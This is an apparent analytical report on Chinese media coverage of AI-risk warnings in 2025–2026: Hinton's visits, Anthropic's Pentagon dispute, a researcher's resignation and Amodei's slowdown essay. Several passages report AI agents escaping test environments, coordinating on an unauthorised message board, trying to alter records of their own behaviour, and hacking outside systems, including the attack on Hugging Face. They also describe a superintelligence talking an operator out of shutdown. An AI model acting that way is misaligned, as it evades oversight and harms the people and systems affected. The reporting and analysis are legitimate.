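China Daily covered the visit in a news report, *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), and in a signed commentary, *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025). Shanghai's city government described a meeting between Hinton and the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, in *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The table compares these three pieces with Yicai's coverage.

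| Article | Kind | Tiger cub | Why AI would seek control | Why people could not switch it off | Cooperation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Qian, Yicai | News report with interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China Daily | News report | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dzodin, China Daily | Signed commentary | Yes | No | Mentioned without the reason | Yes |
| Shanghai government | Notice of an official meeting | No | No | No | In general terms |

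Hinton's tiger analogy reached far more readers than the reasoning behind it. The analogy had an advantage in Chinese because the language already has an idiom, *yang hu wei huan* (养虎为患), for raising a tiger and suffering for it. Chinese reporters used the idiom to sum up the speech, according to *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), an article on Pandaily, an English-language site about Chinese technology. Pandaily also reported that Hinton received a standing ovation when he later joined a panel.

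China Daily's news report was more careful about cooperation than its headline about award winners suggests. It said Hinton expected countries to cooperate on research into keeping AI under human control, but not always to work together against dangerous uses of AI. The newspaper quoted his technical reason, which was that the methods for making an AI benevolent may be "moderately independent" of the methods for making it smarter. If so, a country could share the first without giving its rivals the second. In his interview with Yicai, Hinton proposed that each country do its own research and share the results. He argued that any country that found a way to prevent a takeover would be glad to tell the others, because no government wants to lose control to AI.

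According to the notice about Chen Jining, the blandest of the four, Hinton and the other guests praised the city's progress in AI innovation and governance. The notice does not mention the tiger, but this is weak evidence of censorship because the meeting took place two days before the speech and official notices of this sort rarely contain anything but courtesies.

Harvey Dzodin's commentary altered Hinton's message most. Dzodin, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, contrasted China's plan for global AI governance with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published days earlier, which he called irresponsible. He then wrote that it was clear to him which plan Hinton thought was urgently needed and which Hinton considered "an existential threat to all humanity". Neither Yicai nor China Daily's own reporter recorded Hinton comparing the plans.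 Hinton warned about AI taking control, whoever builds it, and his call for every country to share its safety research doesn't amount to support for one government's programme. China Daily ran the commentary with its usual notice that the views might not be its own.

Other outlets reported other parts of the visit. Sixth Tone, an English-language site from the same Shanghai press group as The Paper, reported the warning alongside Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. China Electronics News, a trade paper under the industry ministry, opened its article, *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), with Hinton's account of how one tradition in AI had started from logic and another from learning in the brain.

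Hinton also held a public conversation with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The commercial site TMTPost put his most startling remark in its headline, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The city government gave its account a much plainer title, *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

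### Coverage in 2026

By the summer of 2026, reporters could connect Hinton's warnings to real incidents. In August Jiemian, a business news site in the same press group as The Paper, reported his alarm at AI agents that had escaped their test environments and affected real systems. It noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such cases. It also included his point that people cannot rely on being cleverer than AI to stay in control, and his admission that nobody knows what AI will be like in ten years.

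The Paper reported on 4 November that Hinton expected a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary collapse of financial or electricity systems, unless people took effective measures. He had made the prediction before a screening of a new documentary about AI. Two days later the commercial site Huxiu retold his interview with the Guardian under a headline about AI tearing society apart.

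Guancha, also private, published a long edited translation of an American television interview on 21 November, with the quotation "China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does" as its headline. Despite the headline, the interview was mostly about superintelligence, AI far cleverer than people. Hinton said superintelligence might be only a few years away and would talk a person in charge of an emergency switch out of using it. He hoped AI could be trained to care about people as a mother cares about her baby, the only example he could offer of a cleverer being that puts a weaker one first. He also called it absurd to let American AI companies regulate themselves, a remark that suited a nationalist site. Still, the translation gave readers more of his reasoning than China Daily had in 2025.

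At the start of December, the argument turned to whether Hinton should be giving such warnings at all. Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, had said that a 10 per cent chance of extinction had no scientific basis and that talk of disaster would frighten the public. 21st Century Business Herald, a newspaper from Guangdong's state press group, posted Hinton's reply on the social network Weibo, under a headline quoting him as saying it would be irresponsible to believe that AI threatens humanity and keep silent.

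### Critics and silences

Open attacks on Hinton are hard to find in state media. In December 2026, a pseudonymous columnist on the portal Sina raised the charge of scaremongering, but only to reject it. The columnist repeated Hinton's comparison of AI to a bus that few people would board if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and credited him with admitting that his old prediction that AI would replace radiologists was a mistake. Guancha's translation included an objection from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who agrees that AI brings urgent risks but thinks the talk of extinction is overblown. The American interviewer had raised her objection, and Hinton had the last word.

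Searches that combined Hinton's name with Xinhua or Global Times found no report by either, and searches of People's Daily and CCTV covered only recent news. Xinhua and Global Times may still have covered him, because Chinese newspaper archives are incomplete online. It would be surprising if Xinhua had ignored a Nobel laureate who spoke on the same stage as the premier. The respectful coverage described here comes mainly from CGTN and China Daily, which serve foreigners, and from newspapers and websites in Shanghai, the city that invited him, so it is weaker evidence of what officials in Beijing read about him.

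### Why Hinton was treated with respect

Hinton's value as a guest explains some of the 2025 coverage. The conference organisers counted 12 winners of major international prizes in the audience, China Daily's headline was about them, and the Party secretary received Hinton in person. But Wenhui Bao had treated him just as respectfully in 2023, when he had no visit to China planned, and The Paper and 21st Century Business Herald did so long after he had gone home.

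The fit with China's diplomacy also explains only part of the coverage. Hinton's call for countries to cooperate was useful to hosts who were proposing a global AI organisation, and it appears in every account of the visit in the table. But CGTN and Wenhui Bao first reported Hinton's fears five months before Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and neither report included a call from him for countries to cooperate. Hinton's and Xi's proposals also differ. Hinton wants governments to share methods for preventing a takeover by AI, while Xi, as DW reported, called at the 2026 conference for a "symphony of international cooperation" and emphasised fair access to AI for developing countries. Chinese outlets could present the two as one cause only by leaving the details vague, as Dzodin did.

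Hinton's independence from any company makes it somewhat harder to dismiss his warnings as hype. He made this argument himself in the interview that Guancha translated, saying that some experts had given up jobs at AI companies to warn the public, while the people who said there was nothing to worry about owned the companies. He admitted that he had also left Google because he was old and wanted to watch more Netflix. Chinese reporters often mentioned his resignation, and Shen contrasted his silence at Google with his frankness afterwards. His independence can't fully explain the coverage he received, because many independent critics of AI never get a full page in Wenhui Bao.

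Hinton's scientific standing is the explanation that fits the widest range of the coverage. State and commercial outlets mentioned his prizes in 2023, 2025 and 2026, whether or not he was in China or had mentioned cooperation. Prizes also help the opposite view get reported. Seven weeks after Hinton's speech, another Turing Award winner, Richard Sutton, told a different Shanghai conference that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some of the people who stoked it stood to benefit. The city government's website reported his speech just as politely, in *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

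Hinton also asked little of China in his warnings. He rejected a pause from the beginning, and the research he wanted would not have required any Chinese company to stop training its models.

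## How turmoil at OpenAI and Anthropic was reported

Hinton left Google on good terms and warned about AI in general. The disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic also affected who ran a company, who could use its products and what its shares might be worth. Chinese writers could therefore present them as real disagreements about safety, or as struggles over power and money with safety as a cover. They tended to emphasise power and money when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026, and safety when one of its researchers resigned that September.

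### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest backer. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

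The directors never said they removed Altman because they thought he was moving too fast, though many people assumed so. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Chinese technology writers freely described the events at OpenAI as *gongdou* (宫斗), or "palace fight", a term for television dramas about scheming at the imperial court. The word makes the directors' concern for safety look like another tactic in a power struggle. The crisis is poor evidence about state media, because it is unclear whether Xinhua, CCTV, China Daily, Global Times and The Paper told the story this way, how they explained the board's motives, or whether they drew a lesson for Chinese firms.

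Americans, too, often saw the turmoil as a power struggle. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that much of the public saw Altman's firing and return as an internal company matter. The safety dispute became clearer in May 2024, when senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

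### The Pentagon turns on Anthropic

On 23 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, summoned Anthropic and demanded unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Within days President Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company" and barred it from federal contracts. Hegseth said he would also declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei.

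On the day of the summons, Anthropic also accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of industrial-scale distillation, that is, of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission. Chinese readers learned of the two disputes together, and the one over distillation strongly influenced how they saw the other.

*China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, published by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes irony as the main feeling on Chinese social media, where few users felt sorry for Anthropic. The company had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025 and had pushed harder than any other firm for limits on China's computing power, and now its own government was about to treat it like Huawei.

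The Paper is the only state outlet whose coverage of the dispute ChinaTalk describes. It presented the dispute mainly as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. This account focuses on power, but it also suggests that principle may have played a part, since employees of rival companies had little to gain commercially by defending Anthropic.

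The commercial site TMTPost went further and declared that the alliance between Washington and Silicon Valley was over. It accepted that Anthropic had ideals but considered them useless. It wrote that idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics were "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power", and that there had never been a neutral zone on the road to artificial general intelligence.

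The private site 36Kr was more cynical. It called the distillation accusations a lobbying document, timed to invoke the Chinese threat while Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon. The dates do coincide, so a wish to save its contracts may explain when Anthropic published the accusations. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, since that refusal caused the dispute and lost it the contracts.

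Guancha, also private, published two columns that disagreed with each other. One, Guanxin (关心), accused Anthropic of behaving like a thief who cries "stop thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data taken without authorisation. The columnist also cited Anthropic's statement that it could trace suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese labs, and argued that a company able to watch its users so closely was the best advertisement for open models, which people can download and run themselves.

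ChinaTalk found this argument a little presumptuous. The makers of open models also sell access through their own servers, where they can monitor customers in much the same way. The column's argument holds only for users who run a model on their own machines.

The other column, Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), is the clearest case of a Chinese outlet treating Anthropic's principles as sincere. It argued that Dario Amodei fundamentally believed highly capable AI was dangerous in anyone's hands. A model without limits could become a tool of mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon whoever owned it, so the limits had to be built in before release. The column traced this belief to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. On this account, Anthropic could draw "red lines in both directions", objecting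 to Chinese distillation and to the Pentagon's demands for the same reason.

The columnist still had some criticism of Anthropic, writing that it had taken part in America's technological contest with China by using the language of national security against Chinese companies, whatever its original intentions.

This reading explains the refusal better than 36Kr's does, because Anthropic held its position even though doing so hurt the company. It is less convincing on China. The column held that Anthropic was worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities and was not hostile to any particular country. But Anthropic's September 2025 ban applied to companies because they were under Chinese control. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), another ChinaTalk article, describes Amodei as deeply committed to liberal democracy and convinced that democracies must lead in AI. Amodei can hold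 both beliefs sincerely, but the belief that democracies must lead does single out particular governments.

Weijin Research, an independent analysis firm, argued that Anthropic's safety-first approach had been both a moral standard and a "powerful commercial moat" that protected its sales to businesses and governments. After the Pentagon's decision, the firm raised an American commentator's question about whether any technology company was truly safe in such a political climate.

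According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers concluded that China had long ago settled whether a commercial company could limit what the armed forces did with its products. In their view, nobody in China had pretended that it could, and the American row was a messy, public discovery of something obvious. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies must hand over user data when the government asks, so one of Anthropic's two bans would hardly make sense there.

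In February 2025, People's Daily published an opinion article in which the scholar Zhu Qichao asked who should be responsible when an AI weapon makes a bad decision. Zhu wrote that people were moving from operating such weapons to supervising them from outside, and that keeping the weapons within human ethics once they worked independently was a major challenge. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because of much the same problem.

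### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

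Coxon's main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors faster than people can check them. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure of the race, and that he objected to private companies taking such a decision alone. Coxon did not say the safety work was fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI's aims match people's), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

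Coxon also gave up money by leaving after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of recklessness would be unlikely to raise their price.

Chinese outlets differed on how long he had been at Anthropic. IT Home (IT之家), a commercial technology site, reported in *有OpenAI背景的Anthropic预训练研究员辞职，警告两公司正拿人类生命赌博* (2026) that he had moved there in July, which would mean he had stayed two months rather than four. Axios had interviewed him, and its figures are consistent with each other, since he had worked four months and had two left of a six-month wait for the shares.

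#### The state outlets

Global Times' website published its report on 9 September, and Guangming Online reposted it the next day. Besides the fears and the caveat about imminent danger, the report kept Coxon's insistence that his warning was not a marketing stunt and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no solution. It also quoted another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. It gave one sentence to the charge that AI companies talk up danger to raise their valuations, followed immediately by Axios' response that months of conversations with insiders had shown growing alarm.

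Two days later the Global Times newspaper ran a longer article by Liu Haoran, who wrote that Coxon had resigned in anger at the unprincipled competition between American technology companies. Liu explained alignment and described how more than 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. He also reported the response in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, spoke of setting up guardrails.

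Liu's opening quotation made Coxon sound more certain than he was. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Liu's Chinese version, they believe it will cause human extinction before 2030. The newspaper's website had kept the "could". The stronger wording makes it unlikely that an editor wanted readers to dismiss the warning.

In the last section, Liu asked whether the race could stop at all. Drawing on American sources, Liu answered that a company is overtaken if it slows down and may lose control if it presses on, and that the White House treats slowing down as a threat in itself. Liu quoted no Chinese experts and named no Chinese company. Three days later, The Straits Times reported the newspaper's attack on Amodei's slowdown essay.

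The Paper's headline called Coxon a top AI trainer who "blasts" American technology giants for betting with human lives. The article changed his deadline from the end of the decade to "within the next ten years", which adds about six years. The Paper may have confused his words with Hubinger's estimate.

Cailianshe, a financial newswire from the same press group as The Paper, said the fear was old and had appeared in the 2023 extinction statement. It also explained p(doom), Silicon Valley's shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity or civilisation. Its list of estimates included 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei, 5 to 50 per cent from Shear, the temporary head of OpenAI in 2023, and over 90 per cent from the physicist Max Tegmark. Cailianshe said that there was no standard way to calculate p(doom) and that it measured only how anxious a person was.

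The most thorough account came from China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), a magazine of the state-run China News Service. *27岁天才，突然辞职* ("A 27-year-old genius suddenly resigns") (2026) began with the shares that Coxon had not waited for, but did not mention the OpenAI shares he kept. The reporter, Shi Hanxu, then gave the evidence that might justify Coxon's fears.

Shi drew on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two American safety organisations. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and used cryptographic signatures to guard against impostors. At least a fifth showed some interest in altering the records of their behaviour. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and one uploaded a malicious software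 package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

Shi was careful with this material. He reported that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off some safeguards, and that Anthropic blamed errors in its tests and had no evidence that its models were pursuing their own goals. Shi also quoted Yoshua Bengio's warning that saying a model "tries" to do something is only shorthand, and noted that Coxon did not think Anthropic had yet sacrificed safety to competition, though Coxon expected that it would have to.

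Under the heading "Who dares to stop first", Shi set out why a slowdown was difficult. No company could be sure that its rivals had stopped too, and nobody had agreed what level of ability should trigger a pause or who would look for secret projects. Outside inspectors might not solve this, since METR had received about 1,300 records from OpenAI but could not examine all the systems involved or run the main model again. Shi also included a reason to continue that was unrelated to profit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that stronger models might be needed to defend against other, more dangerous AI.

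Shi devoted a paragraph to the researcher Timnit Gebru, who says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Shi ended the article by asking who can make a rule that all companies must obey if every one of them knows the danger and none dares to slow down first.

#### The commercial outlets

Commercial sites were at least as alarmed. Zimubang (字母榜), a technology account, wrote that most earlier warnings had come from people who worked on AI's brakes, but now Coxon, who had a foot on the accelerator, wanted to brake as well. Ifanr's (爱范儿) *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) opened with a joke about AI researchers who stare into the abyss and retire to write poetry, then collected worrying statements by seven insiders over four days. It also reported Coxon's lost shares and his point that he could no longer profit from a higher valuation.

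The resignation was also news for investors. In *Anthropic研究员因“失控”AI担忧辞职，安全隐忧蔓延顶级实验室*, written for the financial site Wallstreetcn, Zhao (赵) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of 2 trillion dollars and had built its appeal to investors on responsible development. The repeated departures of safety researchers were bad for that image. Zhao still gave more space to the risk of losing control of AI, and to the lack of any federal AI law in America, than to the share sale.

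Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished two articles from WeChat accounts the day after the resignation. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. Its best evidence was a change in Anthropic's own policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if the risks grew too high, but in February 2026 it said it would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

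The other article, Yin's *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* (尹, 2026), was more candid about China. It reported Coxon's view that commercial pressure made compromises on safety almost inevitable, especially now that new Chinese competitors had joined the race. In *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic*, published a week later, the technology channel of the commercial portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported his opposite complaint that Anthropic's leaders were too wary of both China and the American government, and unwilling to believe that negotiation could work.

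The table shows how seven of these articles explained the labs' failure to slow down, and whether they brought in China.

| Article | Ownership | Why the labs do not slow down | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times' website, 9 September | State | No explanation | None |
| Global Times newspaper, 11 September | State | Fear of being overtaken; commercial motives; a hostile White House | A "global" race, with no Chinese company named |
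| China Newsweek, 15 September | State | No way to verify that rivals have stopped; money; the need for defences | Unnamed "competitors in other countries" |
| IT Home, 9 September | Commercial | Anthropic's belief that nobody else will act responsibly | None |
| Zhao, Wallstreetcn | Commercial | Competition and a lack of regulation | None |
| Yin, on Huxiu, 9 September | Commercial | Competition | New Chinese rivals add to the pressure |
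| Phoenix, 16 September | Commercial | Anthropic's belief that the race is inevitable | Anthropic's leaders are too wary of China |

The three state articles avoided naming China as a competitor. They also did not cite Coxon as evidence of American hostility towards China, although he had told Axios on 9 September that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic. Liu Haoran, writing two days later, did not use the remark, which counts against the idea that Global Times was looking for a Chinese angle in everything the American labs said.

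#### Sceptics in China

Zhang's article of 18 September gives a different picture. She writes that the resignation caused real fear in American society, while China watched "skeptically from afar". She finds that political analysts in Beijing explain American behaviour through balance sheets and opinion polls. They read the same posts and papers as Americans, but search them for a coordinated plot against China and often miss how deeply Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's views on democracy and AI to a Chinese acquaintance with a long career around the field, who could hardly believe that there was nothing more to them.

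Zhang's main example is a blog post dated 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. Most commenters supported Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of great risks as tired alarmism. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically.

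Zhang's account and the press coverage can be reconciled. Liu published his post the day after Amodei's essay, and his readers were reacting to Anthropic as a company that wants to hold China back. The reports in Global Times and on Huxiu came earlier and were about an employee who had turned against the company. A newspaper can also report a warning accurately even if its readers don't believe it.

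Hu Xijin has expressed both attitudes. On 24 September, ten days after calling the slowdown a cage for China, he asked whether Amodei was truly afraid or performing. Amodei had just told the United Nations Security Council that AI might become a risk to all humanity. Hu could imagine AI killing everyone only with a virus, and he doubted even that, reasoning that viruses weaken as they spread and that an AI without hands would need human accomplices. He thought destroying the world's bank records would cause chaos but not extinction.

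Hu wrote that ordinary people felt the danger was exaggerated. He was unsettled that people seemed to take it more seriously the deeper they were in AI research and the higher their position, and he gave Coxon's resignation as one example. He applied the usual suspicion of motives to the optimists, noting that many people would attribute Jensen Huang's optimism to Nvidia's dependence on the AI boom.

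### Whether private companies can govern themselves

Much of the coverage of Coxon suggests that AI companies cannot restrain themselves. Coxon had already reached this conclusion himself. He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but decided that even the most careful company could not develop artificial general intelligence responsibly unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. Yin and Zhao both reported this. Global Times drew the same conclusion from Axios, which described people inside the labs asking governments, or even their rivals, to step in.

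Chinese writers covering the Pentagon dispute also concluded that Anthropic's self-imposed limits would not last, but they gave a different reason. TMTPost argued that the limits would fail because the state was stronger, whereas the articles on Coxon described limits giving way to competition. Events in February 2026 support the second explanation better. That month Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which could have let rivals overtake it, but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance despite pressure from the Pentagon, and lost its federal contracts as a result.

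In February the government wanted fewer safeguards than the company did, which complicates the usual remedy of letting governments decide. Neither Global Times' long article on Coxon nor China Newsweek's mentions the episode, although both discuss who might impose rules on the labs. They also don't mention OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to overrule management in 2023 but lost control of the company within a week. Even if the directors were not acting on a particular safety concern, this was the closest thing to a test of the internal checks that AI companies promise.

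The larger omission is China's own labs, which are in the same race and face the same dilemma, in which nobody dares to stop first. None of the three state articles claims that Chinese companies behave better, and a reporter covering a man who quit Anthropic has no duty to write about DeepSeek. But Liu Shengyu described the dilemma from inside DeepSeek. He expected AI to match his work within six months or a year, and wrote that if he slowed his company's training, other companies' models would still end his career. He had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Apart from the comparison with Hitler, his reason for staying at DeepSeek is close to the one that Coxon rejected at Anthropic, that the technology is coming anyway and it is better that the right people build it.

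The coverage also includes little about how outsiders learned of the dispute. Coxon named his employers, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working for one of them. When Zhu Songchun criticised Chinese AI in 2025, an official clarification followed. Liu's post was still online on 18 September, and DeepSeek had not asked him to remove it, but the post was aimed at an American company. Worried about the censors, he broke off a passage on whether AI might lead to communism.

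## The charge that safety warnings are meant to hold China back

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay agreeing with him that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei asked the leading American labs to slow down and Washington to hold back their Chinese competitors. Global Times had just reported the fears of Anthropic's researchers with little suspicion of their motives, but it treated Amodei's essay as an attack on China.

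Chinese writers who see the warnings as a way to contain China often have to guess at an American motive, but Amodei has said that he wants to hold China back. The dispute is over whether someone with that aim can also mean what he says about the danger of AI.

### The charge before September 2026

Global Times was attacking what it called a "China AI threat" narrative by March 2025, eighteen months before the essay. As the phrase suggests, it was objecting to talk of danger from Chinese AI, not AI in general.

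Global Times explained the thinking behind the charge in its July 2026 editorial, which compared AI to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. The comparison came from a New York Times commentary, which said that Americans see advanced AI as a destructive power to guard jealously, while China sees it as a lower-risk technology to share and sell. Global Times found the analogy imprecise but useful. It argued that people who think of AI as a weapon assume that only a monopoly can make them safe and that any other country's progress is their own loss. It blamed this "technological Cold War mentality" for the export controls, tighter limits on access to the strongest American models and suspicion of open-source AI.

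That argument was about Washington, but Anthropic's own record made it easy to extend to a company known for safety. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before the US Senate's foreign relations committee that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with America. Chhabra also criticised the Biden administration for doing too little to extend America's lead.

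In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the one it hoped for, Washington had tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules and norms for AI. In the other, Washington had not acted and Chinese companies had caught up. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that the company urged tighter export controls again two months later.

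Some independent writers also link safety researchers' ideas to the restrictions on China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI through the computing power it needs. The 2023 pause letter relied on a similar idea when it called for governments to track large computing clusters. Such controls could in principle apply to any dangerous project, but the United States and its allies can also use them against a single country because they control much of the supply of advanced chips.

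### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

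He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm the result. He did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

The top three rows of the table show his plan for pacing. The other rows show the measures against China, as Stan, Global Times and Reuters reported them.

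| Proposal | Who would act | Direct effect on Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Anthropic immediately; other leading companies if governments require it | None |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Leading AI companies in democracies, with government support | None, though they would have time to catch up |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | They would have to slow down too, if their government agreed |
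| No sales of powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China | US government | Less computing power |
| A crackdown on chip smuggling | US government | Less computing power |
| A crackdown on remote access to data centres outside China | US government | Less computing power |
| A crackdown on distillation | US government and AI companies | Less use of American models' outputs |

A rule about China's position connects the two groups of measures. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei held that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

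The proposals also treat the two countries differently. American companies would keep advancing at a rate agreed with their governments. Chinese companies would lose chips and access to data centres whether or not they agreed, and their government would be invited to coordinate only later, if at all. However, Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could in theory begin at once.

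### The "Cold War playbook" article

Global Times replied within two days. It argued that the essay's true purpose was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", even if it might look like a rational statement about safety. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, Global Times also accused Amodei of wanting to preserve Washington's dominance of the most advanced technology and exclude China from global AI governance. It called the result a "silent AI Cold War".

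The accusation about technological barriers is fair, but the one about exclusion is only partly fair, because Amodei's third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Global Times could have better supported the charge of exclusion with Anthropic's May paper, in which democracies write the rules. If China is invited only after others have settled the terms, it is not exactly excluded, but it has good reason to complain.

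An American critic made much the same charge three days later. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, argued that Amodei was agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". So someone can read Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back without being a Chinese nationalist or following instructions from Beijing.

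### The claim that both American camps want the same thing

On 16 September Global Times extended the charge to Amodei's opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium on AI would lose America its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that labs should answer for what they created, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi quoted experts who attributed these remarks and Amodei's essay to the same "protectionist instincts".

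Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that companies call for everyone to slow down when they are ahead but finding it harder to stay there. He predicted that none of them would slow down. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, thought Americans were projecting their own habits by assuming that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Qi also made the charge without attributing it to an expert, writing that Amodei's letter was "geared toward safeguarding the US lead".

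Qi was right that Amodei, Johnson and Bessent all wanted America to stay ahead, but they disagreed about how, and the disagreement matters to China. If American labs slowed down and nothing else changed, Chinese labs would have time to catch up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in the British online magazine UnHerd, took Trump's side and attacked the plan for the opposite reason to Global Times. Amodei's tighter controls were meant to stop Chinese labs from catching up during a slowdown, and they would not be needed for that purpose if the slowdown were only a show.

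Another weakness of the 16 September article is that no American opinion about the speed of AI could count against its charge if both supporting and opposing a slowdown show a wish to contain China. Qi avoided this problem by leaving out Americans who wanted to work with Beijing, such as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. It was urging both governments to use talks planned for September to share concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

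Qi also left out the two developments that Amodei said had changed his mind. One of the experts mentioned "runaway AI risks", but only as an excuse used by companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. A reader of the English article could easily have concluded that the only development that summer was the improvement in Chinese models. Five days earlier, the newspaper's Chinese edition had described the Hugging Face attack in detail.

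### China Daily and the later Global Times investigation

China Daily similarly called Amodei's move "a response to Chinese competition" intended "to blunt China's AI advance", Morales (2026) reported on 16 September in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same newspaper had supported the pause letter in April 2023.

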